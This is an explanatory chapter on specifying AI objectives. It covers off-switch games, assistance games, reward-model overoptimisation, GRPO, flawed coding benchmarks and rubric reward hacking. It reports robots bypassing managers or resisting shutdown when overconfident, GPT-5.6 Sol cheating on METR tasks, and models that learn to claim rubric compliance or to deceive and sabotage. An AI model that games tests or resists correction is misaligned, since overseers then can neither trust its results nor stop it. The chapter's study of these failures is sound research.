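The last column assumes the same error rate in both cases, a simplification similar to one in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025). With these payoffs, a robot that thinks the route is probably good should wait only if the manager's error rate is below the robot's own chance of being wrong. The two are equal when the robot gives the route a 0.9 probability of being good, and above that the robot expects to do better by bypassing the manager.

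Sometimes a robot shouldn't let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the same calculation makes an overconfident robot hard to stop.

### Russell's proposal

Russell argues that AI should replace fixed objectives with uncertain ones throughout the field. He calls the standard model, in which people supply the objective and the machine optimises it, a mistake. It is rational for people to act on their own objectives, but not to deploy a machine with a fixed objective that may well differ from theirs. He would have machines pursue people's preferences, which the machines can't observe directly and must infer from choices, commands, requests and even inaction.

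He would keep fixed objectives as a special case, for tasks where people can specify everything relevant that the machine could affect. A board game qualifies, but a medical recommendation doesn't, because patients, families and hospitals want different things in each case. Researchers would need to rebuild search, planning and reinforcement learning without assuming a known objective.

In support, Russell cites the off-switch result and a proof that, under certain assumptions about the robot's prior, a robot solving an assistance game has nonnegative value to people. He also expects such robots to leave alone things whose value they don't know. A robot uncertain about the fire door would tend to leave it as it was, even if the designer forgot to mention the door.

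### When the prior or the model of people is wrong

The assumptions about the prior matter a lot because the designer has to write it. In the first dock example, the lobby and the corridor tied when one close encounter counted the same as c = 300 seconds of delay. Suppose the true value is 1,000, but the designer's prior covers only values from 50 to 200. The lobby is then better for every value the robot considers possible. If the manager sends it to the corridor, the robot can only conclude that the manager made a mistake, and no amount of evidence will raise its estimate above 200. If its model allows for such mistakes, the robot has an incentive to bypass the manager even though it is uncertain about c.

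One reply is that a fixed objective has the same fault in a worse form, since it amounts to a prior with all its probability on one value. A modest allowance for being wrong can also help a lot. Suppose the robot gives 95% probability to c = 100 and 5% to c = 1,000. Letting the manager choose the route costs 20 whenever the manager wrongly overrules the lobby in the first case, and gains 70 whenever the manager rightly overrules it in the second. With error rate e, the expected benefit is

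0.05 × 70 × (1 − e) − 0.95 × 20 × e = 3.5 − 22.5e

The robot therefore defers to any manager who errs less than about 15% of the time. This is a good argument for wide priors, but it works only if the designer thinks to include large values of c.

The designer can't solve the problem by making the robot doubt everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that a robot with too little confidence is ineffective. They leave the effects of a misspecified model to later work. They also assume that the off switch is the robot's only source of information about the objective. If the robot has other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself.

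As in inverse reinforcement learning, the model of the person can be wrong. Russell answers that machines must model how people actually think, including their limited ability to plan, but he presents this as an open research problem. He also considers conflicts between people an open problem, along with preferences that change over time, which a machine might gradually shape into ones that are easier to satisfy.

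*The Oversight Game* (2025) cites work by Garber and colleagues showing that even aligned agents may resist shutdown when they know something the person doesn't. It also describes a proposal by Nayebi that makes agents accept correction through a strict priority order, without any uncertainty about preferences. Uncertainty is therefore one way to make agents defer, and perhaps not the most dependable when nobody trusts the prior.

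### Assistance games at a larger scale

For years, the computation required was enough to keep assistance games small. The robot has to plan over everything the person might want and every way the person might respond, so exact solutions are feasible only in tiny problems. Earlier studies used fewer than 20 possible goals.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person and an assistant build a house in a version of the block-building game Minecraft, and only the person can see the plan. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns 1 point, and each incorrect one loses 1.

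An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm barely helped. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lost reward, so it learned to build little or nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action by using a neural network to predict the plan and the person's next move, and a search algorithm to choose the assistant's action based on these predictions.

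Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with one assistant that predicts what the person would do next and another that also imitates a human helper. The results below are for a simulated person.

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
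| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study with real players, AssistanceZero scored 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections, removing the other misplaced blocks after a player broke one or two.

This is strong evidence that the computation required need not confine assistance games to toy problems. It is weaker evidence about misspecified priors, because the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses and everyone agreed that a block was correct if it matched the plan. The simulated person also took some work to build, because models that assumed near-optimal play predicted real players badly. The best models combined planning with imitation of five people recorded over 18 sessions. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with reinforcement learning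 from human feedback, the usual way to train chatbots, and only sketched how to apply it to language models.

In conversation, nobody can list the possible goals in advance. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shopper who asks for cake ingredients, then wants a vanilla cake for 12, and later adds that it must contain no dairy. The paper's system uses a language model to propose goals in ordinary words, drop unlikely ones and rank the rest.

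In a small test of the ranking, with 30 multiple-choice questions, success depended heavily on whether the right goal was among the candidates. When the 20 candidates were sure to include it, comparing them in pairs found it every time, while simpler prompts found it 56% to 63% of the time. When a model generated the candidates with no such guarantee, pairwise comparison scored 33%, no better than answering the question directly.

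*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a system for deciding when an assistant should ask the user a question. REVOIR uses a language model to list things the user might want, simulates the answers to a possible question, and estimates how much those answers would improve the result. It asks only if the improvement exceeds the penalty for asking, as in the lava calculation.

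On simulated household tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have not yet tested it with real users. In a separate question-answering test, giving ordinary reasoning models more time to think generally led them to ask fewer clarifying questions.

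The designer also has to set the penalty for asking a question. In the household tests, each question subtracted 0.0005 from a score in which satisfying every preference was worth 1. Asking 20 questions therefore lowered the score as much as a drop of one percentage point in satisfied preferences. The person being asked might consider that penalty far too low.

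## Rewards for training language models

Many of the assistants just described run on language models, which developers also train by reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and each action adds a *token*, which is a word or part of one. The current state and action fully determine the next state, and the reward is usually a single number for the finished answer, so developers specify the objective almost entirely through that number.

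Suppose a prompt asks for a function that plans the delivery robot's routes. The reward for each answer might come from a reward model, a program that runs tests, or another language model that grades the answer against a written list of criteria, called a *rubric*.

| Source of the reward | What people specify | Who specifies it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Comparisons between answers | Raters, and the developers who choose and instruct them | Faults the raters didn't notice, and answers unlike any they compared |
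| Tests or an answer key | Inputs and the results expected | Programmers, often for another purpose | Whatever no test checks, such as security or readability |
| Rubric and grader | Criteria with weights, and a model to apply them | Experts or another model, and the developers who choose the grader | Faults that no criterion mentions or that the grader overlooks |

### A reward model with a drift penalty

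A reward model r̂ scores an answer y to a prompt x. Developers usually fit it to comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, then train the language model to maximise

E[ r̂(x, y) ] − λ KL(π ‖ π₀)

π is the model in training and π₀ is the model it started from. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has drifted from π₀. It is the average of log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over answers that π produces. The developer chooses λ, which sets another exchange rate, this one between reward and drift. Laidlaw and colleagues also used a penalty to keep a policy close to a base policy, but they measured the drift differently.

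The best policy for this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r̂/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a polished one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the polished answer higher by 1. The trained model gives the polished answer 45% of the time with λ = 0.5, and more than 99.9% of the time with λ = 0.1. These percentages stay the same even if the polished answer contains an error that the raters missed. The penalty limits how far the model moves towards the reward model's mistakes but does not prevent that movement, and it also limits how far the model can correct the starting model's mistakes.

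### Measuring overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when optimisation moves a model too far from where it started. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores the gold reward. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on its preferences and then optimised against the proxies.

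One method was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. This gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.2 for 8 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. The other method was reinforcement learning. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold reward followed these curves:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Both curves rise, peak and fall. On the best-of-n curve, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that d, where the divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000.

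Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the gold reward, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Larger language models gained less from optimisation than smaller ones, but their gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. The drift penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence. It worked like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings.

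Some later methods train on comparisons directly, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

The 2022 study did not find a clear rule for how the amount of comparison data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the gain grows roughly in proportion to

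√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence allowed. The reason is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others. Even perfect use of the data can't do better than picking the best of those answers, and the best of n random draws from a bell curve improves only like √(log n).

If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 40%. The rule also suggests allowing only about 2.3 more units of divergence for ten times as many comparisons. The predicted curve fitted the peak gold rewards well, and the trend held when random errors reversed a third of the preferences. For the smallest proxy, however, a curve in log M fitted almost equally well. Aouad and colleagues also used no human raters and trained no policy; they only selected or reweighted answers from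 a fixed model.

### Comparing answers within a group

When a program can check an answer, training does not require a learned reward model. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common way to train on such checks, compares several answers to the same prompt. This reduces the need to train a second network to estimate values, according to the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026).

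Suppose the model writes eight versions of the route planner, and two pass all the tests. A pass earns 1 and a failure 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.43. Each answer's *advantage* is how many standard deviations its reward is above the mean. (Here answers are compared with the group's average, rather than with the best possible action.) The two that passed get +1.73 and the six that failed get −0.58. Training then makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely.

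Now suppose that every test map shows an empty building. Both passing versions get +1.73, although only one has code to steer round people. A third version handles people correctly, but it fails and gets −0.58 because its main function doesn't have the name used in the tests.

| Answers that pass, out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
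| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A passing answer gets a larger advantage when fewer answers pass. When a task is too hard for the model, the only answer that passes may be one that benefits from a faulty test, and that answer gets an advantage of +2.65.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the scale of the reward. If seven answers earn 0 and the eighth loses 1,000 for deleting a user's files, the eighth gets −2.65, the same as if it had lost 1. Changing c from 100 to 1,000 changed the robot's route in the dock example, but such a change has no effect here on a group whose answers differ only in whether they incur the penalty. The penalty's size can matter only when the answers also differ in something else the reward counts, such as whether they pass the tests.

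### Tests as specifications

Masud and colleagues recommend basing the reward on the results of running the code wherever possible. The usual alternative, measuring similarity to a reference answer, tends to capture shared wording better than correctness. But they point out that a program can pass its tests and still be insecure, slow or hard to read. One system they describe, Posterior-GRPO, rewards good reasoning only in answers whose code works. This resembles the rule that ranked policies by speed only after they had met a safety threshold.

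Two audits by OpenAI in 2026 show how often tests fail to match the task they are supposed to check. Both concern software engineering benchmarks, in which a model reads a description of a problem in a real project and changes the code. The model doesn't see the tests, which come from the change the project's own programmers made.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the set | 500 | 731 public tasks |
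| Tasks examined closely | 138 that OpenAI's o3 model often failed | 286 that an automatic filter flagged |
| Result | At least 59.4% of the 138 had material flaws | About 30% of the 731 were broken |

The first audit, in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), found that 35.5% of the 138 problems had tests that checked for details the description didn't require. In one, the tests imported a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the description. Another 18.8% had tests for features beyond those described. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that fixed three. Since OpenAI had picked problems that its model often failed, the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the 500.

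These problems had already been checked when OpenAI built the set in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500, aiming for a set without such faults. At least six engineers reviewed each problem in the newer audit.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated review with a final human judgement found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by five engineers per task found 249. Some tests were too strict, some task descriptions omitted requirements or were misleading, and some tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose this last fault as the most common problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the automated review.

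A company might be too ready to blame the tests its own models fail. But the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole set, in which 15% to 24% of the tasks were judged unsolvable, not counting those that are too easy to pass.

Models do pass some of the broken tasks. The best pass rate on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and if 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 points of that 80.3% must come from them. In the older benchmark, models passed broken tasks partly because they had memorized them. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

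Tests that are too strict make a benchmark understate what models can do. In training, such tests reward a model for guessing what a project's programmers happened to choose, and tests that check too little reward incomplete work. The audits didn't cover training data, but Masud and colleagues describe several systems that train on test results from similar repository tasks.

### How to score cheating

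A flawed test is especially problematic when a model exploits its flaws. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. It defined cheating as trying to score higher by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using methods that the task forbade.

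| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks measure reliably |

The same attempts by the same model therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating wasn't neutral, because it left METR with no data on several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models.

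A reward that can't detect cheating applies the last rule in the table throughout training. The effects may reach beyond the tasks where the cheating occurs. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports Anthropic's November 2025 finding that models that learn to trick their reward systems can also start to deceive and sabotage.

### Rubrics and their graders

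No program can check an explanation of a medical treatment, so developers increasingly score such answers with rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to calculate the reward. A language model acts as the grader and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The answer earns the weight of every desirable criterion it meets and every undesirable one it avoids, and the reward is the weight earned divided by the sum of all the weights.

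Suppose a building manager asks how to keep the delivery robot safe around people. The rubric gives 5 points for stating the stopping distance, 3 for explaining what to do when the robot blocks a door, and 2 for avoiding false statements. An answer that covers both topics but includes a false statement scores 8/10, while a shorter, error-free answer that gives only the stopping distance scores 7/10. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) notes that recent work has changed what criteria require and where they are used in training, but that the reward is still a weighted sum.

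Mahmoud and colleagues separated grader errors from faults in the rubric. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong grader. Three leading models not used in training then checked the grading. The first two rows below give the share of all criteria that each grader wrongly credited on answers from the untrained model. The last two rows cover only criteria that the grader began to credit during training, and give the share that all three checking models rejected.

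| | Weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong grader (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly credited before training, medical | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Wrongly credited before training, science | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| New credits rejected, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Training with the weak grader increasingly taught the model to write answers that the grader credited by mistake. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with rubrics written by physicians, this model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its reward kept rising. The two graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They credited a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some, inferred a claim that the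 answer never made, or accepted something merely on the right topic.

Using a stronger grader did not fix the problems with the rubric. After a model was trained on medical questions with the strong grader, three judges using the rubric preferred its answer to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, they rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

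The likely cause is that about 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. Listing the facts a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational. They trained one model per setting, and the judges without a rubric were language models too, so the judges' preferences may also be flawed.

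A rubric also provides no training signal when every answer in a group earns full marks, because each answer then has an advantage of zero. This happened in 41.2% of the groups of eight answers in one run that *OPD Before RL* (2026) examined. Some of those marks were undeserved, because the model's answers increasingly stated that they met the rubric without including the required explanation. A stricter grader can require supporting text before crediting a criterion.

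Other recent proposals change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) scores a random subset of the criteria at each step, so the criteria vary during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faults in a rubric before training begins. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to decide when to stop training without using stronger judges. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured the probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. Under the weak grader, this measure stopped improving around when the checking models' scores peaked.

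### Rewards from measured consequences

A more radical proposal is to rely less on people's judgements of answers. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that a new generation of agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from their own experience. According to Turing Post's summary, they argue that rewards should come from the consequences of a model's actions, because rewards based on people's opinions limit what the model can learn. For example, a rater might mark down a route planner because its method is unfamiliar, even if delivery times and encounters recorded in the building would show that it worked.

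Their leading example, according to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It learned through continual interaction with a formal proving system, which can check a proof that no rater has seen. Mathematics suits this approach unusually well because a formal statement determines what counts as a proof. There is no such statement for a building, so somebody still has to decide which consequences to measure and how to weigh them, and the sensors may miss some. Some consequences also take months to appear, which makes the reward sparse.

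Adding people's feedback to the measurements would capture some of what the sensors miss. It would also give a capable agent a reason to influence the feedback, for example by pressuring the people who provide it.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He agrees that future systems may learn this way and have more in common with MuZero, a game-playing program from 2019, than with today's language models. He strongly disagrees that researchers already know, even in outline, how to make such systems obey people or care about their welfare.

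Byrnes was less worried about the language models of the time. In the discussion under his post, he suggested that o3's dishonesty came from a minor problem in its training that companies would soon fix without new ideas. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that the problem has been harder to fix than he expected. His main objection doesn't depend on that forecast, because it concerns systems that would rely on reinforcement learning much more than o3 did.
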